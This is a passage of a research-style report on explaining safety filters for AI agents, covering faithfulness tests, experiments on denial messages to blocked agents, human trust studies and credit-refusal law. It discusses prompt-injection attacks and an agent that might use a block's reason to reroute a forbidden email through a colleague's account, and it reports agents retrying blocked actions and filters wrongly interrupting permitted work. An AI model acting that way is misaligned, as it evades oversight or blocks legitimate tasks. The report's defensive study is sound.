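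Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) notes that a partly randomised model may still make meaningful predictions, in which case similar explanations could be right. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail even if they depend on the weights. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

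*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the randomisation test mainly for feature attributions. The test would be of little use for a guard that writes its own rationales, because a guard with random weights would write nonsense and pass automatically. It makes more sense when a separate module writes the rationale, as in REALGUARD. If an engineer randomised the guard's weights but left the module alone, and the module still wrote much the same rationales, those rationales could not reflect what the guard had done.

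### Planting a known rule

Engineers can create a case with a known answer by training a guard to follow a rule they choose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, including one for toxic comments on Wikipedia. They inserted special tokens that appeared nowhere else into copies of some real examples, then labelled each copy according to its tokens. In the simplest version, one token always meant "toxic" and another "not toxic". In harder versions, the label depended on whether two tokens appeared together or on their order.

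The researchers then confirmed that the classifier had learned the rule. It scored close to 100% on new examples with planted tokens, while a classifier trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. The planted tokens were therefore the real reason for the first classifier's answers on these examples, and a faithful explanation method should rank them highest.

Some of the most popular methods did badly even with simple rules, while one that other researchers had considered too simplistic worked very well on BERT, a widely used language model. Settings such as the choice of baseline could make a large difference. A company can't assume that a method that worked on someone else's classifier will work on its own guard.

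*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted rules in classifiers that use both images and text, then looked for an unusual shift in how much the image and the text each contributed. Its method flagged every case in which the classifier had followed a planted image marker and 73.8% of those with planted text, with no false alarms. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how often a coloured block in the training images indicated the correct answer. As classifiers came to rely on the block, the scores that explanation methods gave to the real content of the images should have fallen. With one method, they rose sharply on a dataset of faces when every training image had the block.

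For guards that write rationales, the closest equivalent is to plant a hint and check whether the rationale mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention such hints. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether a hint would change an answer, and concluded that models need explicit training to explain such decisions faithfully.

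Planted rules give the clearest results of any test here, but those results apply only to the planted rules. An explanation method that finds a strange token may miss a guard's vague bias against webmail addresses. Planting a rule also changes the guard, so the guard being tested differs slightly from the one that blocked the office email.

### When nobody knows the true reason

When no rule has been planted in the model, researchers often compare explanations with words that people have marked. This measures plausibility, which can increase as faithfulness decreases. DeYoung and colleagues compared three methods on a classifier of movie reviews that was right about 97% of the time. Methods that agreed more with the human markings scored lower on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness.

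| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |

Faithfulness tests can also disagree with each other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes judging a test by how often it gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. This requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such pairs by editing models so that the reasons for their answers are known.

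Such checks can expose a bad test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried several measures on two models after other evidence had indicated which one reasoned more faithfully. All of the measures found a clear difference between the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order, so an engineer who used only that measure would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a statistically significant result.

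People can also deliberately make explanation methods mislead, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019).

### Which tests suit which filter

Filters with explicit rules or equations allow much more direct tests than guard models do.

| Filter | Useful tests | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Rerun the engine on the recorded facts, then remove each cited fact | The facts, or the translation of the policy into rules |
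| Controller that minimally changes commands | Check that the contributions add up to the correction, then drop a constraint and solve again | The model or a learned barrier |
| Shield with decision trees | Compare the trees with the shield's table in every state | The model of the environment |
| Guard with a risk score | Delete words and compare with random deletions; randomise the weights; plant a rule | Overlapping causes and unnatural text |
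| Guard that writes its rationale first | Edit the rationale; predict verdicts on altered cases | Reasons that the rationale omits |
| Guard that explains its verdict afterwards | Edit the input; predict verdicts on altered cases | Reasons inferred from the input alone |

If the guard writes its rationale after the verdict, editing the rationale can't change the verdict, so the edit doesn't test faithfulness. If a separate module writes the rationale from hidden states, an engineer can swap those states between inputs, as Islam and colleagues did with LR-GUARD. To test the rationale as well as the verdict, the engineer would need to check whether the text changes to match.

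When a filter combines written rules with a classifier, each part needs its own test. Rerunning a rule can confirm that the classifier's "confidential" label led to a block, but an engineer has to test the classifier to find out why it produced that label.

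## Does telling an AI agent why it was blocked improve what it does next?

An AI agent usually keeps working after a filter blocks one of its actions, and it reads the denial message before choosing its next step. If the message doesn't explain the block, the agent may repeat the action or abandon a job it could have finished another way. Several teams have varied the message and measured what agents did next. Giving a reason often helped, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In one experiment, some agents behaved more safely even when the message had nothing to do with the block.

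### Three messages for one blocked email

The filter could refuse the office agent's email without explanation, give the condition that the email violated, or give both the condition and a way to meet it.

| Contents | Message to the office agent |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "The email did not go out." |
| Violated condition | "The filter blocked this email because it would leave the company and you have already read an untrusted web page and a confidential file." |
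| Condition and a way to meet it | The same, followed by: "You can send the file to a colleague, or update the customer's record without emailing anyone." |

After the bare refusal, the agent can't tell whether the email is forbidden or a temporary fault stopped it, so it might reasonably try again. If the message states the violated condition, the agent can see that retrying is pointless but still has to work out what it may do instead. The longest message offers two permitted actions, but only updating the record helps the employee, who never asked the agent to send the file to anyone. In other cases the remedy is an extra step, as when FORGE's message directed agents to a registration tool for approval.

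### With a reason and without one

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. They tested it on simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Agents running on five Qwen models attempted the same 278 tasks under each kind of feedback about blocked calls. With a bare denial, the agent learned only that the call had not run. Full feedback also gave the violated rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

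Agents made 719 blocked calls with full feedback, compared with 983 after bare denials. They were also more likely to meet the missing requirement and then carry out the denied action, which they did for 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) after bare denials. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

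The recovery rates are low partly because many denied actions had no permitted version. Across both kinds of feedback, the filter stopped 268 calls that concerned something the customer did not own and 313 that the policy prohibited entirely. Giving up on these calls was correct, but it does not count as a recovery.

Task success also varied for reasons unrelated to the message. The largest model solved fewer tasks with full feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%), although its recoveries rose from 3 to 10. It solved 43 tasks with bare denials but not with full feedback. In 35 of those, the matching full-feedback run contained no denial, so the message can't have caused those failures.

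Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, found a much larger effect. ActPlane enforces rules inside the operating system, where it can catch actions that a coding agent has hidden in a script. The researchers took 38 rules, such as running the tests before committing code, from real software projects. For each rule, a coding agent wrote five session records, three of which contained a violation. The researchers replayed each record, let the agent under test continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome.

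When ActPlane detected a violation and returned a reason with corrective guidance, the agent then complied 97.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% when the same engine returned a generic denial. However, false positives, where ActPlane wrongly interfered with permitted work, rose from 1 to 18 out of 76. Zheng and colleagues trace 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. A clear instruction probably makes such a rule more harmful, because an agent that follows the instruction will interrupt permitted work.

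Some of ActPlane's rules notify the agent without stopping the action. In the full set of 607 policies from which the 38 came, about two-thirds of the rule clauses only notify. Without its message, such a clause has little influence on the agent, whether the rule is right or wrong. Feedback still did more good than harm, raising correct outcomes from 102 to 144 out of 190. The same language model that ran the agent judged the outcomes and could see the feedback, but the researchers agreed with all the judgements they checked, including 50 chosen at random.

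The evidence from *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) falls between these two. In MetaPermit, a language model answers five questions about each proposed tool call, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. The researchers chose 70 prompt-injection cases that led to denials and ran each with three kinds of feedback. Structured feedback explained which condition had failed, generic feedback stated only that the filter had denied the call, and silent denial gave no message.

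| Feedback | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Task completed after a denial | Two or more denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 42 of 70 | 0 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Generic | 37 of 70 | 0 | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| Silent | 35 of 70 | 2 | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The last two columns cover only runs that contained a denial, and the number of such runs varied with the feedback. Structured feedback did best on every measure, and generic feedback did hardly better than none. But structured feedback led generic feedback by only five tasks, which could be chance.

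### Why the effects differ so much

The main figures from the three experiments measure different things.

| | LEANGUARD | ActPlane | MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds if it | Meets the requirement and carries out the denied action | Follows the rule within a few steps | Completes the user's task |
| Success without a reason | 5.5% | 31.4% | 32.5% |
| Success with a reason | 9.1% | 97.7% | 50.0% |

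ActPlane's agents had the easiest task. They started at the violation and could often comply by running a command, which the message they received often named. LEANGUARD's agents had to complete a whole conversation, and some needed a customer's consent before they could repeat the action. Some of LEANGUARD's models were also much smaller than the 27-billion-parameter model in ActPlane's main test. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, recovered only five times with either kind of feedback.

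The wording of the feedback matters too. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) distinguished between telling an agent which condition it had violated and telling it how to meet that condition. Their agents planned short sequences of commands in 50 text-based games, and a program rejected any plan with an invalid command. In one game, an agent planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. One version of the feedback identified the invalid command and its position in the plan. Another also listed up to 12 valid commands, including the one for taking the spork from the chest.

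The table shows how many games two models won within four attempts.

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position and invalid command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Position, invalid command and valid alternatives | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Almost all the improvement came from the alternatives. Writing the same information in ordinary prose instead of labelled fields gave nearly identical results, 35 and 29 wins. The games needed only two steps to win, so a list of 12 commands had a good chance of including a useful one. An office agent has far more permitted actions, and most of them would not help with the task.

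### Safer behaviour without a true reason

None of the three experiments on blocked actions gave agents a false reason, so they can't show whether it mattered that the message was true. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested altered feedback from a filter that predicts an action's consequences. If the predicted risk is too high, the filter blocks the action and returns its prediction, and the agent proposes another action.

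The researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace, and removed the suggested actions. They left the filter's risk judgement unchanged. In a separate test, they reversed both the judgement and the explanation, so the filter blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B in a set of digital office tasks.

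| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictive filter | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal explanation | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed judgement and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Replacing the normal explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered task completion by 10.49. The agent evidently didn't need a real explanation to behave more safely than it had without the filter, and the blocks themselves may have been enough. An agent loses safety points for breaking rules about tools, data and access, so it has fewer chances to lose them when it gets less done. The explanation seems to have helped the agent finish its tasks.

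The agent scored highest on safety with the reversed feedback but completed very little work, which shows that a safety score means little without a measure of how much the agent did. The result can't show how agents respond to a false explanation alone, because the researchers also reversed which actions the filter blocked.

The pattern also depends on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash behaved like Qwen, but with Gemini-3.7-Flash the irrelevant text lowered both safety and task completion. Gemini may therefore have made more use of the explanation's content.

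An agent may behave better after a block simply because it was blocked, so the improvement doesn't show that the stated reason was true or that the agent used it. An agent can also react to the message without correcting its mistake. In another of the tests, agents could ask for a prediction and were free to ignore it. On the same office tasks, they changed their next action after 88% to 95% of these consultations, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was between 0% and 20%.

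A better test would keep the verdict fixed and change only the reason. One group of office agents could receive the true reason, and another a false one, such as that the attachment might contain malware. If both groups did equally well, the truth of the reason would have made no difference. The false reason might well do harm, since an agent could convert the file to another format and try to send it again.

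Whether each message is true still has to be checked separately. LEANGUARD's rules determine which violation it reports, but nothing verifies its plain-language hint. MetaPermit's reasons can vary between runs. When Ma and colleagues put 50 tool calls through the filter 20 times each, the language model gave the same set of five answers in every run for only 6% of the calls. For 18 of the others, the answers changed but the verdict never did. If those verdicts were denials, an agent could receive different reasons for the same block, each accurately reflecting the answers from its own run.

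### When the cause is enough

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studied ordinary tool failures instead of safety blocks, but varied the message more systematically. Xu and Wu made a tool call fail in 168 tasks, returned one of six messages and let the agent continue from the same point. The agents ran on five OpenAI models and could act only by calling the tools they had. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agents recovered, for four of the seven types of failure.

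| Message | Wrong unit or format | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 83 | 61 | 0 | 59 |
| Cause only | 79 | 82 | 0 | 5 |
| Cause and a remedy that names no tool | 82 | 84 | 28 | 6 |
| Cause and a remedy that names the tool to call | 82 | 84 | 53 | 88 |

When an agent had made a mistake in its own call, the message hardly mattered, because the agent could see what it had written. When a login had expired, telling the agents so was enough for most of them to work out that they should log in again, since they had already done so earlier in the conversation.

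When agents were blocked because they lacked a permission, those told only the cause never recovered. The message "Please re-authorize to continue" helped some agents, and naming the login tool helped more. When agents hit a rate limit, which restricts how often they may call a service, they needed to know which call to repeat. The message "Wait before retrying" was almost useless to agents that had no clock and no way to wait.

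The rate-limit results also show that a true reason can make an agent less likely to finish its task. After the message "Operation failed", agents often retried, which worked because the experiment did not enforce a wait. When told about the limit, most stopped. With a safety filter, stopping may be the right response. An agent that retries a forbidden email until it gets through has recovered in Xu and Wu's sense, even though the email should have stayed blocked.

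### What a wrong remedy costs

Xu and Wu also tested messages that stated the cause but added one of two kinds of wrong remedy. The first kind named a tool that the agent had but that would not fix the problem. With an expired login, recovery was 81% with this remedy, compared with 82% for the cause alone. The second kind called for something the agent could not do, such as running a command in a terminal. That reduced recovery to 45%, although the agent still had the login tool it needed.

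Recovery fell most for GPT-6 Astra, the newest large model, dropping from 75% to 6%, while the older GPT-5.5's fell from 76% to 58%. In most of its failed attempts, Astra left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more closely, so they stop when they can't carry one out. Deleting the impossible instruction before the agent read the message restored average recovery to 82%.

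Denial feedback could easily contain the same mistake. If the office agent were told to have a records manager reclassify the file, it might stop there without updating the customer's record. A person could follow that advice, but not an agent with only email and database tools.

Advice that an agent can't follow can also lead to an unsafe action. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulated household tasks, the filter stopped a robot from pouring water near a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off, which the simulator didn't support. When the agent proposed pouring again, the filter rated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and allowed it. The power strip was still on, and the action failed the safety check.

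Even advice that an agent can follow may lead it to stop too soon. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) compared advice about unfinished steps with a neutral reminder that the agent could take another turn. This comparison matters because an extra turn alone can help an agent finish. Gupta made some tools fail during tasks that involved reading files, creating an issue and writing a report on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects.

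Compared with the neutral reminder, the advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.33 percentage points. It made no measurable difference to GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4.1 gained 1.06 points, although missing results make both comparisons uncertain. GPT-4o mini completed 20 tasks with the reminder that it failed with the advice. In all 20 failures, it hit a rate limit and stopped without calling another tool. It may have stopped because the advice included the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete". A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, lost 7.91 points in a separate experiment.

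Gupta later tested revised advice that also listed the operations that had gone through. With this advice, GPT-4o mini left the files and issues in the right state in at least 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. The gain may have come from the added information, the new wording or both.

A filter with formal rules can check that a remedy is allowed before offering it. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that makes small changes to a denied call and returns a new version only with a proof that the policy would allow it. They ran it on 252 denials caused by wrong values in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. It found a permitted version for 88 of them, typically in about two milliseconds. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent received these suggestions, and how much they would have helped is unknown. The proof shows only that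 the policy allows the new call, so someone still has to specify which changes preserve what the user wanted.

### Could the explanation help an attacker?

An agent that has followed a malicious instruction might use the reason for a block to look for a way around it. If the office agent learns that the outside address caused the block, it could try to send the customer file through a colleague's account. MetaPermit's results show no sign of this, since no attack succeeded with structured feedback and two did with silent denial. But the malicious instructions came from fixed templates and were not adapted to the filter's messages. A determined attacker could send several versions and learn from each refusal.

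Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested a guard that can let an agent proceed, make it refuse, or tell it to revise its plan. The guard explains what is wrong so that the agent can drop the malicious part and finish the user's task. When malicious instructions were hidden in tool results, agents on four models completed between 62% and 81% of users' tasks with this guard, compared with between 1% and 52% with TS-Guard, an existing guard tested in the same system.

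Attacks also succeeded somewhat more often with the new guard, between 6% and 11% of the time, compared with about 4% for TS-Guard. Without a guard, they succeeded between 27% and 99% of the time. The two guards are different models and give different kinds of verdict, so the explanations may not be responsible for either difference. However, an agent that continues its task has more opportunities to follow the malicious instruction than one that refuses the whole job. A filter can limit those opportunities and still give the reason for a block. Claude Code's auto mode does this by returning the reason but stopping the agent after repeated denials.

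## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A driver whose car brakes by itself, or an employee whose email is blocked by a filter, may have to decide whether the system was right. Researchers have tested explanations on drivers, passengers, doctors, and people who watch or give orders to robots. The explanations often changed how much people trusted or liked the system, but it is less certain whether they helped people tell correct decisions from mistaken ones.

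### Cars that brake by themselves

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages on 64 university students who drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The car braked automatically when a collision was about to happen, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road. About one second before it braked, one group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

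The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding. The messages significantly affected only one, the number of times the car strayed over the edge of the road. Students who heard only what the car was doing strayed 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car, so they paid less attention to steering too. This is plausible, but one significant result out of six, with about 16 students in each group, is weak evidence.

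The students preferred to hear only the reason. The message with both parts was associated with the fewest excursions but made them feel worst, perhaps because it gave them too much to take in. A carmaker that chose its messages by asking drivers which they liked would have rejected it.

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. According to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted. Many safety filters can't give an explanation beforehand, because they change a command within milliseconds of receiving it.

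### Wrong reasons for good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied how people respond to wrong explanations when a self-driving car drives correctly. They showed 232 people simulated videos of the car dealing with hazards such as a pedestrian in the road. Each participant saw nine scenarios three times each, with identical driving but different explanations. The first version was correct, and might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third gave the wrong action and the wrong reason. The first two columns of figures are average ratings out of 10.

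| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving | Satisfaction with the explanation | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.16 | 6.38 | 36.5% |
| Wrong reason | 3.68 | 3.13 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.84 | 2.20 | 16.0% |

When the car gave a wrong reason for its actions, people thought less of its driving, even though the driving was the same. Their confidence fell further when the action it wrongly described would have caused an accident.

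These participants could see the pedestrian and compare the explanation with the correct version, so the errors were easy to spot. People may hold a false reason against a system only when they can tell it is false. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. An employee who reads that a blocked attachment "may contain malware" similarly has no easy way to check.

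### Taking back control

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a simulator study in which 64 drivers took back control from an automated car, with either a basic interface or one that gave explanations. The explanations made takeovers steadier, with the car's sideways speed varying 46% less and its steering angle 58% less. They did not make drivers take control significantly faster, whether or not the takeover was planned.

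Trust also rose considerably, but that is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) found that drivers trusted a more reliable system more but were less aware of what was happening around them. An explanation that raised trust could also reduce awareness, so a study needs to measure awareness separately.

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025) examined when passengers intervene. In virtual reality, 36 people rode in a fully automated car that explained itself either aloud or in text, and in some rides they had optional buttons for influencing it. Trust was slightly higher with spoken explanations than with written ones, but the difference was not significant. People who liked the buttons trusted the car more, but this may be because people who already trust a car think better of its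 controls.

Avgousti is mainly concerned with unnecessary interventions, because the simulated car is supposed to handle every situation itself. Real filters make mistakes, so fewer overrides could mean that operators had stopped correcting them.

Some cars provide explanations through force feedback in the steering wheel, similar to the feedback Zhang and Tron designed for robot operators. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a few drivers described gentle feedback as a helpful sign of the car's intentions, while others found strong feedback or sudden jerks intrusive.

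### How should a robot word a refusal?

People may take a robot's refusal as criticism, especially if it refuses on moral grounds. Jackson, Wen and Williams argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019) that the harshness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students a game. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint on how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replied with either a gentle question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

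Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply. A mismatched reply made the robot seem too polite, too direct or too harsh. Jackson and colleagues also report that mismatches made it less likeable, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their data slightly favoured a model in which the request and the reply affected likeability separately over one in which the match between them mattered.

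The researchers had expected a rebuke to make participants think it less acceptable for the robot to comply. The wording changed what participants thought of the robot, but it had no clear effect on how acceptable they found compliance or how serious the request seemed.

Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested four styles of refusal with 31 people who talked to a robot in person. Playing a worker whose teammate had left the room, participants asked the robot to do things ranging from revealing the teammate's pay code to joining in a harmless prank. Direct, formal replies such as "No, that is absolutely wrong" seemed more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal ones such as "What a thing to say." None of the indirect replies was a clear refusal, so participants may have objected to the vagueness more than the informality.

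Neither experiment compared a refusal that gave a specific reason with one that gave none. Jackson and Williams (2020) came closer in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*. Each of 80 people watched one of two videos in which an office worker told a robot to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asked which of two cash boxes the worker meant. In the other, it replied that it could not steal either because stealing is forbidden.

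People who saw the second video thought the robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. They also thought it less permissible for the robot to steal the box, so a badly chosen reply may weaken a rule as well as misrepresent the robot. But the experiment did not test a refusal without a reason, which might have worked just as well.

In the office email example, a harsh message would be a mistake, even though leaking a customer file is serious, because the employee never asked for the file to go to an outside address. "The filter stopped the agent from sending a customer file outside the company" describes the danger without accusing the employee of causing it.

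### Machines that refuse on purpose

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that refuses an order must always give its reasons, partly because the reason determines whether the user may overrule it. Under their proposal, a user who overrules the machine also accepts liability. They report no experiment on how people would use such a scheme.

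| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The order would be inefficient | In an emergency |

The user may not overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders can't consent to a risk that the user chooses for them. The paper is less consistent about danger to the user. It generally allows users to accept a risk to themselves, but it also says that the owner of a robot guide dog, for example, should have no choice when the dog refuses to cross because a car is running a red light.

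Under this scheme, a false reason could let someone overrule a refusal they should not be able to overrule. Suppose a filter stops a warehouse robot to protect a nearby worker but reports that it is protecting the robot's motor. A supervisor in an emergency could then overrule the filter and put the worker at risk.

People also need to recognise unjustified refusals. In simulations for *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that always obeyed had an unsafe rate of 70.2%, compared with 0.5% for a trained robot. The trained robot refused about 19 times per episode, and 78% of its refusals were justified. Explanations that persuaded people to accept every refusal would also have led them to accept the 22% that were unjustified.

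### More trust or better judgement?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reviews several experiments on whether explanations improve people's use of AI advice. In one, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that empty explanations could produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. An empty explanation for the office email might be "The filter blocked this email because it failed the filter's check." The employee learns nothing from this but may still feel reassured.

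Even when a study measures decisions, extra trust can look like better judgement in its results. Suppose a filter blocks 100 actions, 80 of them correctly, and an operator reviews each block. The table shows invented results for two kinds of explanation.

| | Correct blocks upheld, of 80 | False alarms overridden, of 20 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
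| Explanation that only raises trust | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Explanation that helps the operator judge | 70 | 16 | 86 |

The second operator catches hardly any of the filter's mistakes, and makes more right decisions than the first only because the filter is usually right. A study therefore has to report separately how people respond to correct and mistaken verdicts.

Empirical results conflict. Hatherley and colleagues cite Vered and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations did not reduce automation bias (the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking it) and sometimes increased it. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people and AI together sometimes performed worse with explanations than without. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance in some circumstances.

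The most encouraging result comes from Senoner and colleagues (2024), who tested radiologists using an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. When the system also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction, accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher. Experts with these explanations were more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones, like the operator in the last row of the table. The radiologists had the X-ray in front of them and the training to judge whether the highlighted area looked like a lesion.

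People may also stop reading messages that appear too often. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as they see more of them. Most of the actions may have been harmless, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness. But most of the paid testers in Anthropic's later study let a clearly dangerous command through, which suggests that many people approve such prompts without much thought. People could likewise stop reading explanations if every block came with one, even if the explanations were accurate.

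### The defence of post hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues present the case against post hoc explanations in medicine, then answer it. Critics object, as Rudin did, that these explanations only approximate how a system reached its output. They argue that this gives doctors a false sense of understanding. Highlighting part of an X-ray shows which pixels affected a diagnosis but not how they affected it. Critics add that even a perfect account of how the system reached a diagnosis wouldn't show that the diagnosis was right. If explanations also increase automation bias, they could make patients less safe.

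Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and other people rely on those explanations anyway. An explanation can also be useful without being true, as simplified scientific models are. Wang and Yin (2021) found that post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. A doctor who can predict this can better decide how much weight to give the output.

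They also argue that hospitals can reduce the risks. Doctors can consider an explanation alongside information about how the system was built, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. The software can discourage over-reliance by requiring doctors to record their own judgement, or to wait 30 seconds, before it shows its recommendation.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks an explanation must be faithful to be of any use, but it is less convincing when someone has to act on the stated reason. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, the office employee could remove the supposed malware and find the email still blocked.

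### When there are only seconds to decide

Some of the safeguards for doctors depend on having time. The warehouse robot, travelling at 1.2 metres per second, would cover 36 metres in 30 seconds. If the filter has already stopped it somewhere safe, the operator can take as long as necessary, but a driver whose car has just braked on a motorway must decide quickly because staying stopped may be dangerous.

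Checking the explanation is also harder. A radiologist can compare the highlighted area with the rest of the X-ray, but an operator often has to judge a prediction about an event that the filter prevented. When the operator can check, a plausible but wrong reason is especially dangerous. Suppose a filter slows a forklift because its brakes are weak, but a separate model incorrectly infers that the reason was an obstacle. The operator sees an empty aisle, concludes that the filter has made a mistake and overrides it.

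The parts of the defence that operators can prepare for carry over best. During training, operators can learn how often each kind of block is a false alarm and practise predicting what the filter will do. The message can then be as short as Koo and colleagues' "Obstacle ahead", provided it gives the real reason.

Many filters can give the real reason just as quickly. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations of systems whose workings nobody can read, where the alternative may be no explanation. A filter with written rules, by contrast, can report the rule that blocked the action, and a controller can identify the constraint that changed the command. A shield can supply decision trees, although Rieder and colleagues left user testing of these to future work. A guard model may be able to give only a post hoc reason in time, and the operator would probably do better to rely on the guard's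 known false-alarm rate for that kind of action.

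## What should a report on a blocked action record, and when does the law require reasons?

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals of credit to applicants since the 1970s, and their notices are the oldest risk-contributor reports in wide use. European law now requires reasons for several other kinds of automated decision. Most blocked actions fall outside these laws because the decision is not about a person, but the laws are still a useful guide to what a report should record.

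### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days to answer a complete application. A lender that refuses must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. Equivalent statements about the office agent's email would be "The email broke company policy" and "The email's risk score was too high."

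*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these notices, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender may not substitute a more plausible reason, so the law in effect requires the explanation to be faithful.

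Many credit scores are the sum of points given for each factor. The lender has to work out which factors were the principal reasons for a low total. Under the commentary, the lender may use either of two methods, or any other that gives similar results. Both methods identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The table shows invented figures for an applicant who scored 80 when the pass mark was 100.

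| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Age of car | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 80 | 101 | 120 |

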